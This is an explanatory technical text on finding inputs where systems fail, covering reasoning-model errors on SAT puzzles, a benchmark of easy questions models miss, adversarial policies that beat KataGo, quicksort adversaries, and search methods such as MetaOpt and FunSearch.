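AI models may share weaknesses too, but pigeonhole formulas give little idea of where to look for them, because neural networks fail in different ways from SAT solvers. A solver given a hard formula usually runs out of time, and it doesn't give a wrong answer unless it has a bug. A language model writes its answer as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one, so it usually finishes whether or not the answer is right. A tester needs an oracle to notice a wrong answer, and a user without one may never notice it.

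A solver's running time depends largely on how long a proof it needs, but a model's errors may have little to do with proof length. A model can fail on a problem that a short program solves instantly. It can also succeed on a problem that is hard in general, because it has seen many similar examples.

A solver's weaknesses come from its algorithm, so a theorist can prove that clause learning will fail on pigeonhole formulas. A model's weaknesses are unintended and come partly from its training data, and the next round of training may remove them or create others.

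The probability that random tests miss a failure region can be calculated the same way for any system. It is an open question whether AI models have such regions or only make occasional mistakes scattered across all inputs.

### Five kinds of 2-SAT formula

The closest equivalent of the solver experiments uses 2-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most two literals. The clause (not a or b) means that if a is true, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be false. A program can treat each implication as an arrow. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of arrows leads from true to false and another leads back. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the formula, so 2-SAT is easy for computers.

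Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, wrote five generators, each of which builds a different structure into its formulas:

- *Implication cycles* are unsatisfiable, because following the implications from either value of one variable leads to the opposite value.
- *Equivalences* leave some variables free and require every other variable to equal a free one or be its opposite. With f free variables there are 2^f solutions.
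- *Backbones* contain pairs such as (x or a) and (x or not a), which together force x to be true whatever a is. The remaining clauses are easy to satisfy by making all their variables true, or all of them false.
- *Bridges* have one group of clauses that favours true values and another that favours false ones, with a single clause linking the two groups.
- *Copies* repeat a whole formula with new variable names.

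A small implication cycle has five variables and six clauses:

(not a or not b) and (b or c) and (not c or not a) and (a or d) and (not d or not e) and (e or a).

If a is true, the first clause makes b false, the second makes c true, and the third makes a false, which is a contradiction. If a is false, the fourth clause makes d true, the fifth makes e false, and the sixth makes a true, which is also a contradiction. So no assignment satisfies all six clauses. The generator makes longer cycles the same way, and a cycle with L variables always has L + 1 clauses.

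Es-sebbani and colleagues turned the formulas into plain sentences, such as rules about which doors are open, and gave them to seven open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of implication cycles that each model correctly called unsatisfiable.

| Model | 5 clauses | 20 clauses | 50 clauses | 100 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 97 | 82 | 77 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98 | 88 | 65 | 52 |
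| QwQ 32B | 98 | 65 | 40 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 93 | 57 | 40 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0 | 18 | 12 | 20 |

A coin toss would score 50%. Llama's scores are low mostly because it tends to answer "yes", as it did for 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas. This tendency also gives it high scores on satisfiable ones. It correctly answered "yes" to 98% of the bridge formulas with 200 clauses, but when asked for a solution it never gave a valid one. Llama would have ranked first on these bridge formulas in a benchmark that used only satisfiable formulas and scored only the yes-or-no answer.

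The zeros for the two Phi models are partly due to Es-sebbani and colleagues stopping those models after 16,384 tokens and counting unfinished answers as wrong. Across the study, this limit cut off 30.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers and 14.9% of Phi-4-reasoning's. GPT-OSS-120B never reached its limit, so its fall from 93% to 40% must have another cause.

### The effect of structure at a fixed size

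Longer cycles are also longer inputs, so the table can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of size. Comparing different kinds of formula with 50 clauses each shows the effect of structure more clearly. GPT-OSS-120B gave valid solutions for 98% of backbone formulas, 83% of bridge formulas and 8% of equivalence formulas. In a backbone formula, the model can deal with each pair of clauses separately, whereas in an equivalence formula, a mistake about one equivalence can invalidate the whole solution. The formulas may still have different numbers of variables.

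The researchers also varied one property at a time within each family. For equivalences, a higher ratio of free to dependent variables made the formulas much harder. But raising that ratio at a fixed number of clauses adds variables, so the formulas again grow.

The cleanest test changes the point where an implication cycle turns back on itself. In the example with variables a to e, each starting value leads to a contradiction through a chain of three steps. The generator can lengthen one chain and shorten the other without changing the number of clauses or variables. Es-sebbani and colleagues expected very uneven cycles to be hardest, but at 75 clauses the balanced ones were harder, possibly because a single clause fixes the first variable in the most uneven cycles, so the model can follow one chain of forced values without trying both values. The effect was statistically significant at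 75 clauses but didn't appear consistently at other sizes.

Bridge formulas also tended to be hardest when the two groups of clauses were about equal in size. If nearly every clause favours true values, setting every variable to true almost solves the formula, and a model can do well with that shortcut.

These results show that structure affects accuracy at a fixed size, but they are much weaker than the solver results. Each setting has 60 prompts, but these are only ten formulas in six wordings each, and the wordings of one formula tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, a score of 50% would mean five formulas out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. The large differences between families would still be clear with that much uncertainty, but many of the smaller ones would not.

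### Reordering, renaming and rewording

If a model followed a reliable procedure, the order of the clauses wouldn't affect its accuracy. Shuffling them changed accuracy significantly in all four main families, though only weakly for implication cycles. Equivalence formulas became easier when shuffled. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that adjacent related clauses can lead a model to commit early to a wrong pattern. Language models aren't the only systems sensitive to order, since shuffling had also changed how long solvers took on hardware-verification formulas. But order makes a solver take longer, whereas it makes a model get the answer wrong.

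Moving only the linking clause in a bridge formula made no significant difference. The researchers had expected a late link to cause trouble, but the models often restated the clauses as an unordered set before starting work.

The paper did not report a separate test of renaming alone, but two of its experiments are relevant. In one, the six wordings used different kinds of name, including people, rooms and letters, and accuracy was similar across them. In the other, a backbone formula with 50 clauses was followed by a copy of itself under new names. A reader who noticed the copy could reuse the first half of the solution, but the models found these formulas about as hard as ones with 100 different clauses. New names don't seem to reduce accuracy much, but the models also rarely recognize when two parts of a problem are the same except for the names.

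Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when another language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. Errors in the stories could explain part of the fall. An automatic check caught many of them, but if one clause in 100 were still wrong, about 39% of stories with 50 clauses would contain an error. Changing a single clause can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the difficulty of extracting the clauses from the prose.

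### Random 3-SAT with ten variables

In an earlier study, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used random formulas instead of structured ones. They generated about 5,000, including 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables, and presented the problem as a menu puzzle. Each diner is satisfied if the group orders at least one dish that diner likes or leaves out at least one that diner dislikes. The model must find an order that satisfies everybody or report that none exists.

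GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy on random 3-SAT problems with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the ratio where these problems are hardest for solvers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate in this hard region than the other models were in the easy regions.

The drop can't have quite the same cause as the peak in solving times, though the two look alike, because ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments and a program can check them all in a fraction of a second. The number of solutions probably matters more. With ten variables and 20 clauses, an average of about 71 assignments work. With 43 clauses, which is near the hard ratio, the average is about three. With 110 clauses there is almost never a solution, so "no" is nearly always right. A model that makes plausible guesses will therefore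 do well at both ends and badly in the middle. Hazra and colleagues found that most models did better on formulas with more solutions, whereas R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number.

R1 was also nearly perfect on random 2-SAT. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results on implication cycles, because the two studies tested different models and probably different formula sizes. The satisfiability of a random 2-SAT formula is most sensitive to small changes at about one clause per variable, which means about ten clauses for a formula with ten variables. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B also scored at least 95% on implication cycles with ten clauses. The results would conflict only if a model that solved large random 2-SAT formulas failed on structured ones of the same size.

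Hazra and colleagues review proofs that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve every 2-SAT formula without writing intermediate steps, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. With enough correct steps, it can in principle solve them all. These proofs don't show whether a particular model has learned to take those steps, so that has to be tested by experiment.

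### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily a test can produce what looks like a structured failure. In June, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't reason.

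One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. If a move takes ten tokens, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000. The limit was 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed at 13 disks, however well it understood the puzzle.

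Another puzzle asked models to ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the tests included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Alex Lawsen pointed out both problems in a reply the same month, and reported that models did well on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but it was right that those river puzzles are unsolvable.

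The limit doesn't explain every failure. Models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at around ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted, although their reasoning also used some of the allowance. Occasional errors could explain much of this, because they would make accuracy collapse as disks are added even if no position were harder than any other. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 31 moves for five disks 97% of the time, but all 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. At 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never finish correctly.

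The Apple study's best evidence of a structured weakness is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Neither the output limit nor a small chance of error at each move can easily explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few larger river puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the training data to check it.

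A tester can guard against such mistakes by checking that every item has a correct answer and that the answer fits within the limit. The tester should also count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, as the 2-SAT study did, at least in each model's overall results.

### Repeatable failures and occasional slips

Models have improved greatly since then. By November 2026 they had helped produce a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published that month by a team at Google, tests whether models still fail on tasks that most people find easy. It contains 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same reasoning. One question shows a picture of coffee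 mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them.

The team kept an original question only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without search, code or other tools.

Repeated runs can separate failures on particular inputs from slips that could happen on any input. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, failed 2.2% of the time. If those failures were slips spread evenly over the questions, Astra would get a question right in all four runs about 91.5% of the time (0.978^4) and would almost never get one wrong in all four. Instead, it got 97.5% of the questions right in all four runs and 2.1% wrong in all four. Nearly all of its errors therefore came from about a dozen questions that it got wrong every time.

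The table divides the results of four runs on the same question this way. The last column gives a stricter score, the chance that all four runs are correct on all four questions in a family.

| Model | All four right | Mixed | All four wrong | Whole family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
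| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

Weaker models make many more slips, but they also consistently fail more questions. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in the family score to questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half to questions with mixed results. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes many slips, but it doesn't fix the questions that a model consistently gets wrong.

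Wrong answers made up 95% of all the failures. Kelly and colleagues separately report refusals and runs that reached the output limit. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached its output limit in 2% of runs.

### Whether the repeatable failures form regions

The inputs in a failure region share a describable property, so a repeatable failure on one question isn't enough to establish a region. Each family was designed around such a property, since its four questions all need the same skill. If the model lacked that skill, it should fail all four.

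When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed exactly one and answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail a similar one. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. The property that matters for failure is evidently narrower than "counting objects" or "following a rule".

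Different models tend to fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 runs for the other three combined. Something about it makes it difficult for models from several companies, even though reviewers had checked that its logic matched the others and that its answer was clear.

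About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. The gap between text and image questions varies a lot between models. Astra's family score was 8 percentage points lower on questions with images than on text-only questions, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower.

Another 8% of wrong answers came from models answering the familiar version of a question. A model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed the condition that makes that answer right. This failure region only makes sense for a system that learns from text. The altered riddle is no harder than the original and may be easier, but it closely resembles something common in the training data.

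A language model assigned these causes, and Kelly and colleagues checked only some of them by hand. A second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases, so the broad proportions are probably right, though both models may make some of the same mistakes.

Across 19 types of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Among the final questions, the models did slightly worse on those that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%).

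These figures can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The team chose questions on which earlier models had failed, which made the test better at finding failures but unrepresentative. The results also don't show that people are more reliable overall. A single person was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, while Astra was right 97.8% of the time over all the questions. But people's mistakes were mostly individual slips, and most people still got the right answer on a given question.

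### How far reasoning and code tools help

Longer reasoning helps mainly with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. More reasoning can catch a calculation mistake, but it apparently does little when the model has misread the image.

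The same distinction suggests which failures code tools can prevent. A model that can run programs doesn't have to follow 100 implications itself. It can write a 2-SAT solver in a few dozen lines or call an existing one, and the length of the cycle then hardly matters. It still has to turn the problem into clauses correctly, the step that seemed to cause trouble when the clauses were hidden in stories. Likewise, a program can print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi without error, but it can't correct a count of mugs when the model has failed to see some of them.

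Neither the 2-SAT study nor the Google test measured models with tools, so they don't show how much of this gain models achieve in practice. Without tools, the best current models now almost never fail on short mathematical and rule-following tasks, where Astra's family score was 98.3%, but they still fail repeatably on some images. The 2-SAT study tested none of these newer models, and results on short tasks don't show whether they would fail on long implication cycles.

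### How a weak program beats superhuman Go players

The clearest example of a failure region in a neural network comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned mostly by playing against itself, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human.

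Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned from the results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they report that the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can easily beat the program.

The attacker wins by creating one kind of position. It lets KataGo build a connected ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and then loses a huge group and usually the game. Most strong human players would see the danger many moves earlier.

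These positions form a failure region with a description simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program online, without help from a computer. The attacking program also won some games against other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against.

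KataGo's usual tests had missed the weakness because its opponents were mostly copies of itself, other programs trained in similar ways, and people trying to play well. These opponents had little reason to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround it. Millions of ordinary games could therefore confirm that KataGo was superhuman while rarely reaching the positions where a beginner's trick would beat it.

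The researchers' first attack also shows why the rules of a test matter. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when a strict computer scoring rule gave the attacker the win. Go players objected that KataGo would have won under the scoring people normally use. The ring attack doesn't depend on the choice of scoring rule, because KataGo actually loses the stones.

### Defences against the ring attack

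The obvious remedy is to train on the failing positions. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the new versions resisted the original attack much better. Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

For the second defence, they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved version, and repeated this several times. The third defence tested a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points step by step, and some people suspected that this goes wrong when a group forms a loop. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

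Newly trained attackers beat all three defended programs, winning 91% of games against the version trained on ring positions, 81% against the version that had gone through repeated rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variations on the ring. Because the vision transformer also lost, the original type of network is unlikely to be the whole cause of the weakness.

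The defences made attacks harder, and each protected against some attacks that had worked before. But training on examples from a failure region taught the programs to handle only those examples and others close to them. A KataGo version that beats every known ring attack may still lose to a new one, so beating old attacks doesn't show that the weakness is gone. As of that 2024 study, no defence had withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

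Go programs should be relatively easy to defend, because the rules are exact, every finished game has a clear result, and a program can generate as many training games as its developers' computing resources allow. Language models have far more possible inputs, and there is often no reliable way to determine which answers are wrong.

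## Searching for the inputs on which a system fails

The program that beat KataGo found the ring attack by learning from the results of its earlier games. Testers can look for failures in other systems the same way, by using the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

### Testing as an optimisation problem

*Adversarial instance generation* means searching the valid inputs for those on which a given system fails or does worst. As an optimisation problem, it is to

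maximise F(x) over all x in V,

where V is the set of valid inputs and F(x) measures how badly the system does on x. F can be the running time, or the distance between the system's answer and the best possible one. If answers are simply right or wrong, F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and an oracle decides which. A measure with only two values gives a search little guidance, because every passing input looks equally far from failure. Running time is more helpful, since an input that takes two seconds is a better starting point than one that takes one second.

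Random fuzzing runs a program on many randomly generated inputs. In its simplest form it ignores earlier results when choosing the next input, so it will hardly ever produce a pigeonhole formula or a long sorted list. Perturbation testing makes small changes to a known input, such as renaming its variables. The correct answer often stays the same, which makes the output easy to check, but the method only tests inputs close to known ones. An adversarial search can also start from random or known inputs, but it keeps the changes that make the system do worse and builds on them.

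### An adversary that chooses the list during the sort

Doug McIlroy, who wrote the Bell Labs sorting routine with Jon Bentley, later found a way to make almost any quicksort slow, including that one. The standard C sorting function never looks at the items itself. It calls a comparison function that the user supplies. McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, supplied one that leaves the values undecided and makes them up while the sort is running. It follows three rules:

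1. At the start every item is undecided. An undecided item counts as larger than any item that has a value.
2. When the sort compares two undecided items, the adversary gives one of them the lowest unused value. It tries to choose the pivot.
3. When the sort compares two items that both have values, the adversary answers according to those values.

One version of quicksort takes the middle item as its pivot, or the right-hand of the two middle items if the number of items is even. This version is fast on sorted lists. In this example, it sorts five items, A to E, and an adversary guesses every pivot correctly.

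| Items left to sort | Pivot | Value it receives | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | C | 0 | 4 |
| A B D E | D | 1 | 3 |
| A B E | B | 2 | 2 |
| A E | E | 3 | 1 |
| A | none | 4 | 0 |

Each pivot turns out to be the smallest item left, so each pass removes only one item. The finished list is 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, and sorting it took ten comparisons, the most possible. A sorted list of five takes six, and a randomly ordered one takes 7.4 on average. The adversary's answers are consistent, so this is an ordinary list, and the same sort will make the same ten comparisons if run on it again.

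In practice the adversary can't identify the pivot, so it guesses that the pivot is the most recently compared item that still has no value. A wrong guess has little effect, because at most two items receive values during a pass and nearly all the others still end up on the same side of the pivot. Against the sort in Digital Unix, the method forced about n²/4 comparisons. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) notes that the quicksort in the GNU C library takes quadratic time on the same kind of list.

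The developers of OpenBSD, a version of Unix, keep the adversary among their regression tests, which check that old faults haven't returned. A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c* gives the number of comparisons it forces on 4,096 items:

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

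The toy quicksort needs about 56,500 comparisons on average to sort 4,096 items in random order, and the adversary makes the random-pivot version do about 150 times as many. Introsort starts as a quicksort but, after too many bad splits, switches to heapsort, which never takes quadratic time.

The adversary also works against random pivots, because it chooses the values after seeing which comparisons the sort makes. But the list it produces is slow to sort only with that series of random choices, and a second run on the same list would probably be fast. The guarantee for randomised quicksort still holds, since it covers lists fixed before the program makes its random choices.

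The method is specific to quicksort. McIlroy found that it forced insertion sort to make only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest any sort can make. A tester who relied on it for insertion sort would wrongly conclude that the program is always fast.

### Evolving hard instances from running times alone

McIlroy's method depends on knowing how quicksort works. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, tried a search that needs only the ability to run the solver. For SAT, they used formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals each, so 3,000 whole numbers describe a formula. The search repeats four steps:

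1. A general-purpose optimisation program proposes 3,000 numbers.
2. A decoder turns them into a formula.
3. The solvers run on the formula, and the search records the time.
4. The optimiser uses that time to choose its next proposals, for example by changing a few numbers in the slowest formulas so far.

They set the instance size so that a random instance takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which makes tens of thousands of trials practical. They recommend screening 20 optimisers with 15,000 trials per run, then running the best ones with 100,000 trials.

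Hardness depends on the solver, so they ran three SAT solvers with different techniques on each formula and counted only the fastest time. One was CryptoMiniSat, which uses parity reasoning, and another removed symmetries before it started. A formula that is hard for only one technique therefore gets a low score.

The hardest evolved formula was 26 times as hard for the three solvers as the hardest one from a random sample with the same budget. In a scheduling problem with ten jobs and five machines, the commercial solver CP Optimizer took 238.6 seconds on the evolved instance and 4.5 seconds on the hardest of 100,000 random ones. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, the hardest evolved 20-city instances took several times as long to solve as the hardest classical benchmark instance measured, which has 229 cities. The gain was only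 two- to threefold for the problem of finding a route that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once and returns to the start.

The evolved SAT formula was harder than 78% of the 498 SAT competition formulas of similar size. The formulas that were at least as hard all came from families that people designed using expert knowledge of what makes formulas hard. This fits the counting argument about regular inputs. A search that changes a few literals at a time gets little reward for building part of a regular structure, because the difficulty may appear only when the structure is complete, as in a pigeonhole formula.

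A search can also overfit. Many solvers make random guesses controlled by a starting number, or seed. If every trial uses the same few seeds, the search may find instances that are slow only with those seeds, like the formula that took Gent and Walsh's solver a week because of one bad guess. Fravel and colleagues therefore tested their final travelling-salesman instances with seeds the search had never used, and they report that the search had overfitted. The travelling-salesman comparison above uses the new seeds. The team also retimed all the final instances on a single machine, because timings from the shared computers that ran the search were unreliable.

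They propose that anyone who publishes a new algorithm should report the hardest instances that a fixed-budget search can find for it. This would be most useful for new problems, where researchers often have only random instances to test on.

### Rewarding diversity as well as difficulty

A search that rewards only difficulty tends to return many versions of the same failure. Gao, Nallaperuma and Neumann (2016), in *Feature-Based Diversity Optimization for Problem Instance Classification*, instead kept only sufficiently difficult inputs and rewarded variety among them. They searched for inputs on which 2-OPT does badly. 2-OPT is a simple method for the travelling salesman problem that starts from a random tour and replaces two of its links with two others whenever that shortens the tour.

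The search keeps 30 instances. In each round it copies five of them, moves one city slightly in each copy, and discards any copy that is no longer hard enough. An instance with 100 cities is hard enough if 2-OPT's tour is on average at least 20% longer than the shortest one. The search then removes the instances that add the least variety until 30 are left.

To measure variety, they sort the instances by some feature f, such as the average distance of the cities from their centre. An instance between two others scores

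(its f − the next lower f) × (the next higher f − its f).

Suppose four instances have values of 0.30, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50. The second scores 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0010 and the third scores 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, so the third is removed. The instances with the lowest and highest values always stay if no other instance shares their value.

Among hard 100-city instances, an ordinary search for difficulty had found values of this feature spanning 0.058. The new search widened the span to 0.192, even though each instance had to be slightly harder than the old average. Two features together had separated the older hard instances from easy ones quite accurately, but the groups overlapped in the more varied sample. A tester who studies only the failures found by an ordinary search may therefore describe the failure region too narrowly.

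The search varies instances only in the features that the tester chooses, a weakness it shares with instance space maps. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead changes the target during the search. It evolves instances that separate two solving methods, stores them, and writes new methods to handle them, so the pair of methods to separate keeps changing.

### MetaOpt and the worst case of a network heuristic

The methods of Fravel and Gao treat the solver as a closed box. A tester who can write down what the system does can instead give that description to an optimisation program and ask for the worst input directly. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, which does this for *heuristics*, fast methods that don't guarantee the best answer.

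One of these, demand pinning, routes traffic on Microsoft's wide-area network. It sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large demands as well as it can with the remaining capacity. This can work poorly, as in the following five-node network. The links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units. A longer route from 1 to 3, through nodes 4 and 5, can carry 50. Customers want to send 100 units from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. If a demand of 50 counts as small, the heuristic sends it through node 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each large demand, so the network carries 150 units. The best routing sends the small demand along the longer route and carries all 250.

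To find the worst case in a large network, MetaOpt chooses the demands that maximise

OPT(demands) − H(demands),

where OPT is the traffic that the best routing carries and H is what the heuristic carries. Each of these is itself the result of an optimisation, and standard solvers can't handle one optimisation nested inside another. MetaOpt therefore rewrites everything as a single problem, in which the solver chooses the demands, the best routing and the heuristic's routing together.

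To maximize the gap, the solver has to find the best routing. But it could also increase the gap by making the heuristic's routing artificially bad, for example by sending nothing. MetaOpt prevents this with constraints that only the heuristic's real result can satisfy.

Suppose part of the heuristic sends as much traffic x as possible over a link of capacity c to meet a demand d. The real result is the smaller of d and c. The following constraints force x to equal it:

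x ≤ d, x ≤ c, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, u + v ≥ 1, and x = d·u + c·v.

Whatever values the solver gives u and v, d·u + c·v is at least the smaller of d and c, so an x below both would violate the last equation. This is a simple case of the duality theorem of linear programming, which supplies such constraints for any linear problem.

The product d·u multiplies two unknowns, which slows solvers down. MetaOpt can avoid this product by allowing each demand only a few values, such as zero, the limit for a small demand, and the maximum. On a 12-node network, this restriction reduced the gap MetaOpt found for demand pinning by only 4%. MetaOpt also splits large networks into clusters and solves each cluster separately before adding the demands between clusters.

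On a 197-node network, MetaOpt found demands for which the gap between the traffic carried by the best routing and by demand pinning was 33.9% of the network's total link capacity. Namyar and colleagues compared MetaOpt with random search and two methods that improve an input step by step, and it found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as those of the best alternative. The worst-case gap could be larger, because MetaOpt is not guaranteed to find it when it uses restricted values and clusters.

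The tester can add constraints on V to make the demands more like those of real customers. Real traffic is sparse and mostly local, so the researchers allowed large demands only between nodes at most four links apart. The share of node pairs with any traffic fell from 54% to 12%, but the gap fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%. This makes the failure more plausible, though it doesn't show how often such traffic occurs.

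Limiting a search to realistic inputs sometimes makes the worst failure it finds less severe. First-fit decreasing packs items into bins by taking them from largest to smallest and putting each in the first bin with room. MetaOpt found a set of items that fits in six bins but takes eight with this method, an example that had taken theorists decades to find. When the search was limited to at most 20 items, with sizes in multiples of 5% of a bin, the worst case it found took seven bins.

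The researchers also used these failures to improve demand pinning. It did worst when small demands travelled long distances, so they pinned only small demands between nearby nodes, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller in one setting. They then tried running demand pinning alongside a second heuristic with different weaknesses and taking the better result each time. MetaOpt found demands that triggered both weaknesses at once, and the gap shrank by only 6%.

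### Searching over programs instead of inputs

A search over short programs that print inputs is much better at finding regular inputs than a search that changes numbers one at a time. *FunSearch*, from Google DeepMind, works this way. It gives a language model a program and asks for a better one, runs the new program, scores the output, and stores the result for later rounds.

Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, used FunSearch to search for inputs on which four heuristics perform badly. One was Best Fit, which puts each arriving item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The items arrive in random order, and FunSearch looks for item sizes that maximize the average number of bins used divided by the smallest possible number.

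The researchers compared FunSearch with a local search that makes small random changes to 13 item sizes. The local search reached 1.478, with irregular sizes such as 0.003, 0.068 and 0.540. FunSearch reached 1.497 with a few sizes repeated many times, and the researchers simplified its list to six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7.

The best packing of this list fills two bins exactly, one with each size. But Best Fit usually mixes the sizes in the first bin, and no mixture of sixths and sevenths adds up to exactly 1, so some space is wasted and at least one item needs a third bin. Only about one order in 200 avoids this. With more items of each kind, the ratio approaches 1.5, whereas the highest ratio theorists had previously proved was 1.3.

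FunSearch's advantage was much larger on an algorithm for the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The algorithm adds items one by one and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and value. It is efficient only if the list never gets much longer than it is at the end. Local search found a case where an intermediate list was 1.93 times as long as the final one, and FunSearch found one where it was about 647 times as long. The researchers extended this case to a family of cases in which the ratio grows faster than any polynomial.

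These comparisons somewhat favour FunSearch, since each local search stopped after three minutes. But a program also has the advantage that people can read and generalise it. Nikoleit and colleagues did this by hand, though some of FunSearch's other programs were full of unexplained constants, which made them hard to generalise.

Inputs on which a heuristic fails can also improve the search for better heuristics. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) notes that FunSearch normally scores new heuristics on random inputs. On a network-routing problem, FunSearch found heuristics that came closer to the best possible performance when it scored them on adversarial inputs.

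### Changing an instance without changing its answer

Some researchers train neural networks to solve combinatorial problems directly, for example by predicting whether a formula is satisfiable. A wrong prediction looks the same as a right one, so the tester needs to know the correct answer. An exact solver can provide it, but often can't solve the hard instances that a search is meant to find.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues dealt with this in a 2022 study, *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They start from an instance whose answer they know and allow only changes that provably preserve that answer. In the package-installation formula, the solution is to install Y alone, so x is false. This makes the clause (not x or z) true whatever else it contains, so a tester can replace z with any other literal and the formula stays satisfiable.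 Adding clauses to an unsatisfiable formula can't make it satisfiable. For the travelling salesman problem, the study gives a condition under which a new city fits between two neighbours on the shortest tour and leaves the rest of the tour unchanged.

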